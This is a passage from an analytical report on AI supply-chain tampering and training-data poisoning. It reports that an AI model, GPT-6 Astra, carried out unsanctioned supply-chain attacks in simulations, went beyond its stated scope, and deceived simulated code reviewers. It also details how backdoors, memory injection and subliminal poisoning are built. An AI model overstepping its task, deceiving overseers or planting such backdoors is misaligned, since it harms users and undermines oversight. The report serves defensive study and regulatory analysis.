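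| Settings and prompt template | Small text files that come with the weights | Hidden instructions may enter every conversation |
| Software library | Code that loads the model or connects it to other programs | Anything the program has permission to do, such as reading passwords |
| Hosting site | The place where people publish and download components | Which file a familiar name leads to |
| Tool server | A program that offers tools to an agent | What a tool does, and the description of it that the model reads |
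| Agent extension | A package of instructions and code that adds an ability | The agent's instructions and the code it runs |

Many older models are stored in pickle, a Python format that contains instructions for rebuilding an object. An attacker can add instructions that run malicious code when the file is loaded. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and a short description of them. Switching to these formats prevents this attack almost entirely, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

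Compression stores each of a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This changes the file, so the original developer's signature no longer applies and the insurer has to trust whoever did the compressing. Testing the original model can also miss harmful behavior that appears only in the compressed version. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), researchers at ETH Zurich built models that behaved normally at full size and harmfully after compression.

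A model's name is also weak evidence of its origin. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that they could register abandoned account names on Hugging Face. Software that still requested a model under the old name then received whatever the new owner had uploaded there.

### An intact file can hold a bad model

A file has integrity if it is identical to the one its publisher released. Behavioural integrity means that a model does what its developer intends, even on untested inputs. Security tools are very good at checking file integrity but much worse at checking behavioural integrity.

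To check a file, they use a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short number, usually 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Finding another file with the same hash would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. A publisher signs a model, M, by applying a secret key to its hash:

σ = Sign(secret key, H(M))

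Anyone who has the matching public key can then check whether the signature σ belongs to the file they received.

Suppose the developer signs a clean model M, and an attacker later breaks into the hosting site and replaces it with an altered version, M′. The attacker can't make a new signature for M′ without the developer's secret key. When the insurer downloads M′ and computes H(M′), the result doesn't match the original signature, so the insurer knows not to use the file.

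Now suppose the attacker acted earlier, for example by poisoning the training data, so that the finished model, B, already contained a backdoor. The developer doesn't know about the backdoor and signs H(B). The insurer receives exactly B, so the hash matches and the check passes. The signature has worked correctly, because it proves only that the holder of the key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since.

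The insurer could try to find the backdoor by testing the model. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or about 1.25 × 10^14, possible triggers. Testing them all at a million a second would take almost four years, and adding a fourth word would raise that to about 200,000 years.

Defenders can search more cleverly than this, and scanners sometimes find traces of a backdoor. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that defenders can't feasibly find by trying inputs and comparing outputs, so nobody should expect a general test of this kind to always work. The proof concerns classifiers, and it doesn't show that anyone has done this to a language model.

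Ordinary performance tests are a weak check for tampering. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named the wrong person as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1% on the benchmark the company used.

### What hashes, signatures and component lists prove

A hash on its own proves only that two files are the same. If the insurer copies the expected hash from the page that offers the download, an attacker who controls the page can change both the file and the hash. A signature removes this weakness if the insurer already knows which public key to trust and nobody has stolen the secret key. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It signs a list of hashes for all the files in a model's folder, so it can also protect the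 settings and prompt template.

A provenance record describes how a component was made. For software, it identifies the source code, the service that built the program and the time of the build. If the service signs the record, a buyer can spot a release that someone uploaded from an unexpected place, but the record doesn't prove that the source code was harmless. Records for models are also harder to verify than records for software. Another programmer can often rebuild a program and compare the results, but repeating the training of a large model costs millions, and small differences in hardware can produce different weights. The buyer therefore mostly has to trust the developer's account of what went into the model.

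A bill of materials is a list of components. Microsoft's Courtenay Ngo describes an AI version that records the origin of the datasets, the model's identity, architecture and licence, the libraries used in training, and security data such as hashes. Its main benefit comes after something goes wrong, which Sheh and Geappen compare to a food recall: a manufacturer that has kept batch numbers can find the contaminated products and leave the others on the shelf. Likewise, if someone discovers a backdoor in a popular model, a company with a good list can identify within minutes which of its products contain it.

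Ngo considers these records essential for detecting altered files, but they reveal changes only if somebody compares the hashes and the attacker couldn't edit the records too. Even complete records don't prove that any component is safe.

Buyers often don't have a complete list of a product's components. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, warns that a standard vendor questionnaire may describe the supplier's security programme without revealing the open-source model, outside dataset or cloud service inside the product. The formats for these lists are also still developing. According to Sheh and Geappen, the two main standards for software lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added fields for models and training data. TAIBOM, a British project, aims to describe whole AI systems, but in 2025 it still covered only a single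 neural network and its dependencies.

### Three attacks that needed three different checks

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models it had found on Hugging Face. Both were pickle files with code at the start that connected the victim's computer to an attacker's server. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because the files used an unusual kind of compression and were partly broken. Python carries out pickle instructions in order, so the malicious code ran before loading reached the broken part. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the company's report and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than a live attack, and it named no victims. A rule against pickle files would have helped, but a signature would not have, since the uploader could have signed the files.

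A more serious attack came in March 2026, when attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python library that lets a program call models from many companies in the same way. These versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's maintainers said in their security notice that they traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that their build process used and that attackers had already tampered with.

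The malicious LiteLLM versions appeared under the project's real name on PyPI, the official index of Python packages. A hash check would have passed because the downloaded file matched the one on the index. Pinning each component to an exact version, and changing it only on purpose, did help. The maintainers reported that their official ready-to-run image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. Anyone who requested the newest version in the few hours before PyPI blocked it could have received the malicious one.

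A tool's publisher can also be the attacker. A programmer with no connection to the email service Postmark published postmark-mcp, a free tool that let AI agents send email through the service. Koi Security reported in September 2025 that early versions worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the programmer controlled. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi guessed the number of affected organisations from downloads, so the actual damage is unclear.

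A signature on postmark-mcp would have been genuine, and an accurate bill of materials would have listed the tool, so neither would have exposed the problem. A customer could have found it with simpler checks, by asking Postmark whether it had written the tool or by comparing version 1.0.16 with its predecessor and seeing the new line. The insurer in the example might well have done neither for a free tool that had been working for weeks.

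### When the agent does the tampering

An agent can also be the source of tampering, as with the malicious package in Anthropic's tests and the attempt on an open-source project in AISI's July 2026 tests. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before its public release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action reached a real system. AISI told Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and ran it without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

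Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra completed an attack on a software project outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer tests. Astra also deceived simulated people who reviewed the code.

AISI then reran the 10 scenarios that most often led to an attack, stating more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Astra completed an attack in 4 of 49 runs (8%), down from 26 of 50 (52%). Some of the drop may have happened without the clearer wording, because AISI chose scenarios with unusually high attack rates, but the drop is too large for that to be the main explanation. Clear limits therefore seem worth writing, but they aren't enough by themselves. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that AISI also found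 Astra often recognised the scope of its task in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. The reply was always an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that probably no person had written it. The two older models never asked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It is good for agents to ask first, but this protects nobody if the company answers their requests automatically.

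As with the earlier hacking tests, the 29.2% is not an estimate of what Astra would do in an office. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI still concluded from the transcripts and the earlier real incidents that Astra might attempt the same behavior outside a simulation.

Reading the model's written reasoning may not give enough warning. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's own tests, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. But in the same tests, Astra produced about half as many serious warning flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

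Users of open-source software can't rely on a valid signature to detect this kind of attack, because once a maintainer accepts the malicious code, the project builds it into the next release and signs it. People have already done this without AI. In 2024 it emerged that someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program in many Linux systems, and had then put a backdoor into its official releases. A Microsoft engineer discovered it because logging in had become about half a second slower. That attack took a person a long time, but an agent could pursue many such attacks at once, while the volunteers who review the code have no more time than before. In AISI's July incident, a maintainer's refusal stopped the attack.

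### What the frameworks ask for

NIST's Generative AI Profile clearly identifies this risk in its entry on value chains, which appears in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. The entry covers "non-transparent or untraceable integration of upstream third-party components" and poor vetting of suppliers. NIST adds that the risk is worse for generative AI, partly because the training data is too large for people to check and many products reuse a small number of models.

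The main actions for this risk are in two subcategories of the "govern" function. Under GOVERN 6.1, NIST suggests contracts that set security requirements, a list of approved providers, an inventory of outside parties with access to the organisation's content, and updated checks before buying. Under GOVERN 6.2, which covers failure, an organisation should record where it relies too heavily on a supplier, prepare fallbacks and incident plans, and monitor outside systems after deployment. The "manage" function, as listed in myctrl.tools' *Manage 3*, also includes actions to test for data poisoning and malware and to reassess a model after fine-tuning.

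An insurer that did all this would know its suppliers and have a plan in case one of them failed. But none of these actions includes checking a model's signature before running it, avoiding file formats that can carry code or pinning the version of a library. This is probably because the public working group behind the Profile concentrated, according to the introduction, on governance, content provenance, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. The suggested actions mostly follow those topics. Content provenance means where a piece of content came from, for example whether a photograph is genuine or AI-generated. The Profile therefore has much more on tracing a model's output than on tracing the model itself.

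Of the documents compared here, NIST's SP 800-218A comes closest to matching how tampering works. Published in the same month, July 2024, it adapts NIST's guide to secure software development to generative AI. It recommends that the model's producer provide hashes or signatures for the model and its components and keep provenance records. Whoever acquires the model should verify its integrity, provenance and security before use, and scan and test it for malicious content. The guidance covers datasets and settings as well as weights.

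SP 800-218A still has two main limits. It includes a recommendation to "verify the security" of a model, which no current test can fully do, and rewording the document would not fix that. NIST also deliberately limited its scope to the development of models and of software that includes them, leaving out deployment and operation.

The security part of the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to protect their models against unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, so most of its measures keep outsiders away from the weights. Those measures also make tampering at the developer's premises harder, and the Code includes checks of training data for signs of tampering and protection against sabotage by insiders or by models themselves. However, it doesn't explicitly ask developers to sign the weights they release. A developer could protect a model well until publication and still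 leave the insurer unable to tell a genuine copy from an altered one. The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but an attacker could still have reason to tamper with a weak model that is used in thousands of products.

For a company like the insurer, the most usable advice comes from security agencies. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* summarises their recommendations to prefer secure file formats and transparent sources, check hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of verified model versions. For software, the agencies call for malware scanning and integrity checks. They also recommend testing a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards. These tests should reveal a decline in performance, but they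 could easily miss a backdoor.

None of that guidance is binding, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns part of it into law. From December 2027, manufacturers of most products with digital components must draw up a bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. For an AI product, that might mean naming the model but not the datasets and older models used to build it. An AI-specific list would include more, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) describes such lists as still under discussion, at an accelerating pace, among agencies, standards bodies and companies.

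Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) finds that many risks to AI data are risks to data of any kind, and that existing NIST and ISO controls, such as access limits, monitoring and encryption, could reduce them. That is a reason to apply these controls now. Existing controls could also reduce much of the tampering with software and tools. The attack on LiteLLM was an ordinary software attack on an AI library, and companies could have limited it with precautions that long predate language models. Altered files, fake packages and stolen publishing accounts remain a problem mostly because frameworks don't point to known controls and organisations don't use them. But researchers don't yet have an adequate solution for a backdoor that was in the model before the developer signed it.

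### Components that arrive after the purchase

Nearly all of these checks assume that a company chooses its components and examines them before using them. Sheh and Geappen give an example in which this assumption fails. A software update adds AI to the keyboard on a clinic's tablet, although nobody at the clinic decided to buy an AI system, and the doctor who fills in patient records may not notice.

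This is routine with agents. Many connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool server sends the agent a list of tools with a description of each, and the scaffolding puts those descriptions into the model's input. Suppose the insurer examines and approves a tool server in March, and in June the operator changes what a tool does or adds a sentence to its description telling the agent to include the customer's file with every request. If the server runs on the operator's own machines, the insurer never had a program to hash, so it has to trust the operator's word that the tool hasn't changed.

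Agents can also choose new components themselves. A coding agent that needs a library may install one that no employee has heard of, and it may get the name wrong. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) tested 16 models on 576,000 pieces of code and found that almost 20% of the packages they recommended didn't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for an agent to install the package. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the error rate needs to be very low if an agent installs packages without a person reading the list.

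Public collections of extensions add to the problem. In early 2026, Koi Security examined all 2,857 extensions on ClawHub, a site for users of the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. The count doesn't show how often people installed the malicious extensions, but it suggests that letting an agent pick its own extensions from an open site would be a poor idea.

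A purchasing review can't cover a component that nobody has chosen yet. The Profile's closest guidance is to monitor outside systems after deployment, but it doesn't specify what to look for. SP 800-218A stops before deployment. OWASP's list for agents addresses the problem more directly. Its supply-chain entry covers tools, descriptions and other agents that a system loads while it runs, and its remedies include pinning and signed components.

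The insurer could apply the same idea with ordinary software. It could let agents install packages only from an internal store of versions that staff have approved. It could save a hash of each tool's description and suspend the tool if the description changes, although this wouldn't detect a change in what the tool does if its description stayed the same. It could also wait before accepting any new release. A delay of one day would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within hours, but not the bad version of postmark-mcp, which Koi reported after about a week. Waiting would also delay repairs for known weaknesses, so staff would need a way to let urgent ones through.

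Some tools will still change without anyone noticing, so the insurer also needs limits enforced outside the tool. If its email service allows messages only to the customer named in the claim, the service will block a hidden copy to a stranger, whichever version of the tool made the request.

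## Data poisoning

A model that its developer signed honestly and delivered intact may still contain behaviour that an outsider planted through its training data. An attacker could target the small insurer's claims agent by publishing text where the original developer will collect it, or by slipping examples into the insurance documents that an unknown third party used to fine-tune the model. An attacker could also add a false document to the files the agent searches, or get the agent to store false information in its memory.

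Models receive most of their training text during pre-training, the first and longest stage, and this text comes largely from the web. A retrieval store is a collection of text that software searches for passages relevant to the current question, adding them to the model's input. Agent memory works similarly, except that the agent writes the notes itself and rereads them in later sessions.

| What the attacker poisons | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts | How to undo it |
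|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Anyone who can get text onto a web page that developers collect | As long as anyone uses the model or a version built on it | Remove the poison and train again, at great expense |
| Fine-tuning data | Contractors, dataset publishers, and whoever runs a model that generates examples | As long as anyone uses the fine-tuned version | Go back to the earlier weights and fine-tune again without the poison |
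| Retrieval store | Staff, customers and anyone else whose documents enter the store | Until someone removes the document | Delete the document from the store and its search index |
| Agent memory | The agent, and so anyone whose text it reads | Until someone deletes the note, possibly many sessions later | Delete the note and any later notes the agent based on it |

The insurer can delete a bad document or note in seconds if it knows which one, but deleting it won't recover a payment the agent has already made. Poison in the weights is much harder to remove, because no single number in the file contains it.

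### Mistakes, propaganda and injected instructions

Poisoning is deliberate, unlike bias that a model picks up from old records. If the insurer's records undervalue claims from poor districts, a model trained on them will probably do the same. Staff can find this problem by comparing outcomes across districts, since the error appears in ordinary cases. An attacker who plants a backdoor tries to keep ordinary cases looking normal, so the same comparison may not reveal it.

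It isn't always clear from the data whether someone meant to poison it. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the think tank FDD, treats the Russian "Pravda" network of disinformation sites as data poisoning, because the network floods the web with material that changes what language models present as fact. Each article might pass for bad journalism. A developer who drops unreliable sources removes both deliberate disinformation and bad journalism without having to tell them apart.

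Prompt injection, unlike poisoning, works through the model's current input and does not change its weights. Its influence ends when the hostile text is removed from the input. This distinction is harder to draw for systems with memory, which can retain the text and return it to later inputs.

Suppose a claimant writes a letter instructing the insurer's agent to remember that repairs by Hill Garage need no inspection, and the agent saves a note. Three weeks later, another customer claims for a repair by Hill Garage. The scaffolding finds the note, the model reads it, and the agent pays without an inspection. The letter was an injection, and the note is poisoned data that remains even if someone deletes the letter. The log for the day of the payment contains no hostile text from outside.

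A subtler letter would mention that Hill Garage is on the insurer's approved list, without giving any instruction. A filter that looks for instructions would miss it, and the agent may still save the claim as a fact.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a similar attack, in which a web page corrupts an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. It also cites an experiment called MINJA, in which attackers used ordinary queries to plant false memories with a 98.2% success rate. That figure does not measure the harm that followed. The survey covers work up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests for attacks that carry over between sessions, so buyers have little basis for comparing products.

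### The 250-document study

Earlier research had shown that attackers could poison web data cheaply. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) recounts attacks that exploit how datasets are assembled, for instance by editing Wikipedia, and experiments in which the effects of poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of the pre-training data survived later training. Researchers usually described the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data, but for a large model even 0.01% is a great deal of text.

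In October 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged that way of measuring the threat in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with an excerpt from an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

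Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the average prediction error per token (the −ln p used in training). Fluent text has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough.

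A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the smallest normally trained on 12 billion:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller in the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

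### Why the count matters more than the share

If an attack needed 0.1% of the training data, attackers would have to poison more documents as models grew, and developers could reasonably expect their largest models to be the safest from poisoning. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would be about 9 million documents.

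If the attack needs 250 documents regardless of the dataset's size, a larger dataset no longer protects against it. A larger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to put the documents.

A likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model does after that phrase. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example. In a separate experiment, however, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

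The study has important limits. The pre-training attack made the model produce gibberish, which is a nuisance but doesn't steal data, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their largest model was also small compared with current commercial systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Researchers have since tested two of the missing steps, getting the documents into a training set and making the behaviour harmful.

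### Comments on other people's websites

A poisoned page is useless to an attacker if the developer's filters throw it away. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in a public comment section would reach a training set. They looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the standard cleaning software for an open model. The poison survived text extraction on 71.9% of the pages, and 5.5% of those pages got through the filters:

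0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. That is feasible for software that posts automatically. The estimated rate may be too high because it assumes that the attacker can post wherever a comment system exists and that no moderator deletes the comment. It may also be too low because it includes pages with no comments, which an attacker would skip.

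The filters removed most of the poison, but mainly because they rejected most pages, poisoned or not. Pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned pages. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the models came to favour the same company. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed much of this shift, and more of it in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%.

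### From gibberish to a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to create an agent that would download a program from an attacker's address and run it on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data.

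One of the two triggers tested was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. With the second trigger, the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the training data is released, because the victim supplies the trigger.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and runs the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command for 92.7% of prompts with the path trigger if it had learned from prose, but only 3.2% if it had learned from imitation conversations. The prose is also harder to filter out because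 it has no unusual format.

The 92.7% needs some unpacking. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If every attempt had the same chance q of success, then

1 − (1 − q)^32 = 0.927, so q ≈ 8%

Because prompts differ, the average for a single attempt would be at least 8% and probably higher, which is still far too high for an agent that can run programs. With the rare string, the figure for 32 attempts was 10.5%.

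The attack also took many poisoned documents. The smallest dose tested was 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens. A dose of 0.1% would have been around 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish study. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. A dose 20 times larger produced only 0.8%, so chance clearly affected these low figures. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage mattered. It also doesn't prove that 250 documents can hijack an agent.

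Success rose with model size in every setting, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found after fine-tuning. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning can often correct a general preference, but rarely a response to a trigger that is absent from its data. Neither group tested a model anywhere near the size of today's leading systems, so it is uncertain whether success rises or falls with size at that scale.

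Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned models also never produced the attacker's command on one set of everyday command-line tasks.

### Traits that pass through innocent-looking data

All the poisoned data described so far contains something a reader could in principle object to. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes starts to express a love of cats, although its training data never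 mentions cats.

That paper argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little compute because it trains only a small set of additional weights. Other researchers have found the effect in more settings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new kinds of training task, though not for every animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicted the preference. But the evidence was mostly limited to teachers and students built from the same model. If the effect requires a shared model, an attacker would have fewer possible victims.

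Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got around this restriction in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that referred to the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief, but students from other model families trained on them still picked up the admiration.

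They then tested 11 defences that work on the data. Neither word counts nor an AI judge with a full description of the attack flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. GPT-4.1, trained on the Reagan data, named Reagan in about 80% of answers to questions about its favourites. The rate was still 64% after the judge filtered the data and 60% after another model paraphrased every answer. Paraphrasing worked better against the Stalin attack, reducing mentions of him from 33% to 8%, and a classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped that attack altogether on a smaller model.

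This attack does depend on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and a version with a backdoor was half poisoned. A few hundred comments therefore wouldn't be enough, but an attacker could publish a useful-looking dataset that other people download whole. The stranger who fine-tuned the insurer's model might have used such a dataset.

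Poisoning therefore does not always take a constant number of examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reviews experiments in which clean data made no difference, weakened the poison, or tied the behaviour more closely to its trigger. In one, replacing a quarter of the data with examples from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated subliminal learning. The paper adds cases in which more clean data strengthened the effect of a fixed amount of poison. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors that make agents use tools secretly, again found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold. A rule such as "no more than 0.1% of the data may come from unverified sources" would protect against some of these attacks but do almost nothing about others.

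### Searching the data

Reading a sample of the data is the most obvious check. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 100,000 at random. The chance that the sample includes even one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 22%

For a 95% chance of finding a poisoned document, reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents. At a minute each, this would take one person working full time more than ten years. The reviewers would also have to recognise the document as an attack, and a programmer's note about a repair doesn't look like one.

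Software can scan all the training data, and even an imperfect filter can help. In the gibberish study, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 didn't, so a filter that removed 60% of them would have defeated that attack. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 documents and still have 250 left. Filter designers also have to know roughly what to look for, which is why filters did so badly against Phantom Transfer. A related approach, data attribution, tries to calculate which training examples caused a behaviour. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it can't do so reliably.

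### Searching the model

Other researchers look for signs of a backdoor in the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor and relies on three common signs. When a trigger appears, a poisoned model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. Poisoned models also tend to repeat pieces of their poisoning data when prompted with the special markers from their chat format. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor behaviour. The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

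Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, both clean and backdoored by its researchers. It reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms. A company that scans thousands of downloads needs to know the exact false-alarm rate, because even a 1% rate would mean ten false alarms for every thousand clean models.

The scanner works best when a trigger always leads to the same output, such as a fixed sentence or command. Microsoft says the scanner works less well on open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and recommends using it as one defence among several. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which can give clues to a trigger without finding it. On a model with a trigger based on the word "deployment", the method listed phrases such as "you are now deployed"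 first, but none of them activated the backdoor.

Some methods examine the model's internal activity. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers used this activity to distinguish prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they already knew the trigger. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing a model's activity before and after training can reveal a trait it has picked up. A developer with both versions could make this comparison, but the insurer could not because it has only the finished model.

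### What Article 15 and the Profile require

The EU AI Act and NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) both name data poisoning. Article 15 of the Act requires technical solutions for high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The same requirement covers model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component.

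Article 15 doesn't specify a test for poisoning, a detection rate or a limit on untrusted data. The resulting evidence is mostly documentation, in which providers must describe where their training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and what cybersecurity measures they took. A provider whose filter catches 95% of the poisoned examples in a test and one whose filter catches 5% could write very similar descriptions. European technical standards are supposed to add detail. The duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest, so regulators have time to ask for test results as well.

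The Profile defines data poisoning as an adversary compromising a training dataset to manipulate a model's outputs or operation. It suggests red-teaming for resistance to poisoning, testing for poisoning in the supply chain, and documenting the origin and history of training data. It doesn't explain how a red team should test for resistance or what result would be good enough. NIST's guide to secure AI development, SP 800-218A, goes a little further by recommending that developers analyse data for signs of poisoning before training. FDD claims that the guide has serious gaps in its supply-chain controls for training data. The guide does cover the subject, but the criticism is fair in that it doesn't tell developers which signs to look for.

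Company safety policies add little on data poisoning. The thresholds in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly concern dangerous capabilities, and a backdoor can leave a model's measured capabilities unchanged. Their security commitments focus on preventing theft of model weights. The EU Code of Practice does call for checks of training data, but it too sets no standard for them.

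### What a buyer can find out

Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's servers, so they can't inspect its data or weights. They also can't run Microsoft's scanner, which needs the model's files. The EU AI Act requires developers to tell companies that build on their models, among other things, the type and origin of the training data and how it was prepared. The public summary may accurately list Common Crawl, but it can't show which comments on which pages were poisoned.

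FDD wants US agencies to demand an AI bill of materials that shows where a model's data came from. This would help a buyer avoid whole sources it distrusts, such as a dataset subject to state censorship, but it wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents in a widely used source.

Buyers can still question the model. When Draganov and colleagues did this, an AI judge flagged a problem in every test of the model with the plain pro-Reagan poison, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The method did much worse when the behaviour needed a trigger. A buyer therefore has to rely mainly on limits around the model. Hu and colleagues recommend controls that check an agent's commands before they run, since the attack must end in a command whatever the trigger. Similarly, the insurer could have its payment software refuse any repair claim that lacks an inspection report.

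### Is there anything to require?

A defender of the present texts could argue that their vagueness is justified because no test can prove that a model is free of poison. A law requiring such a test might even encourage developers to run a weak one and present the result as a guarantee. This is a good argument against requiring a certificate that a model is clean.

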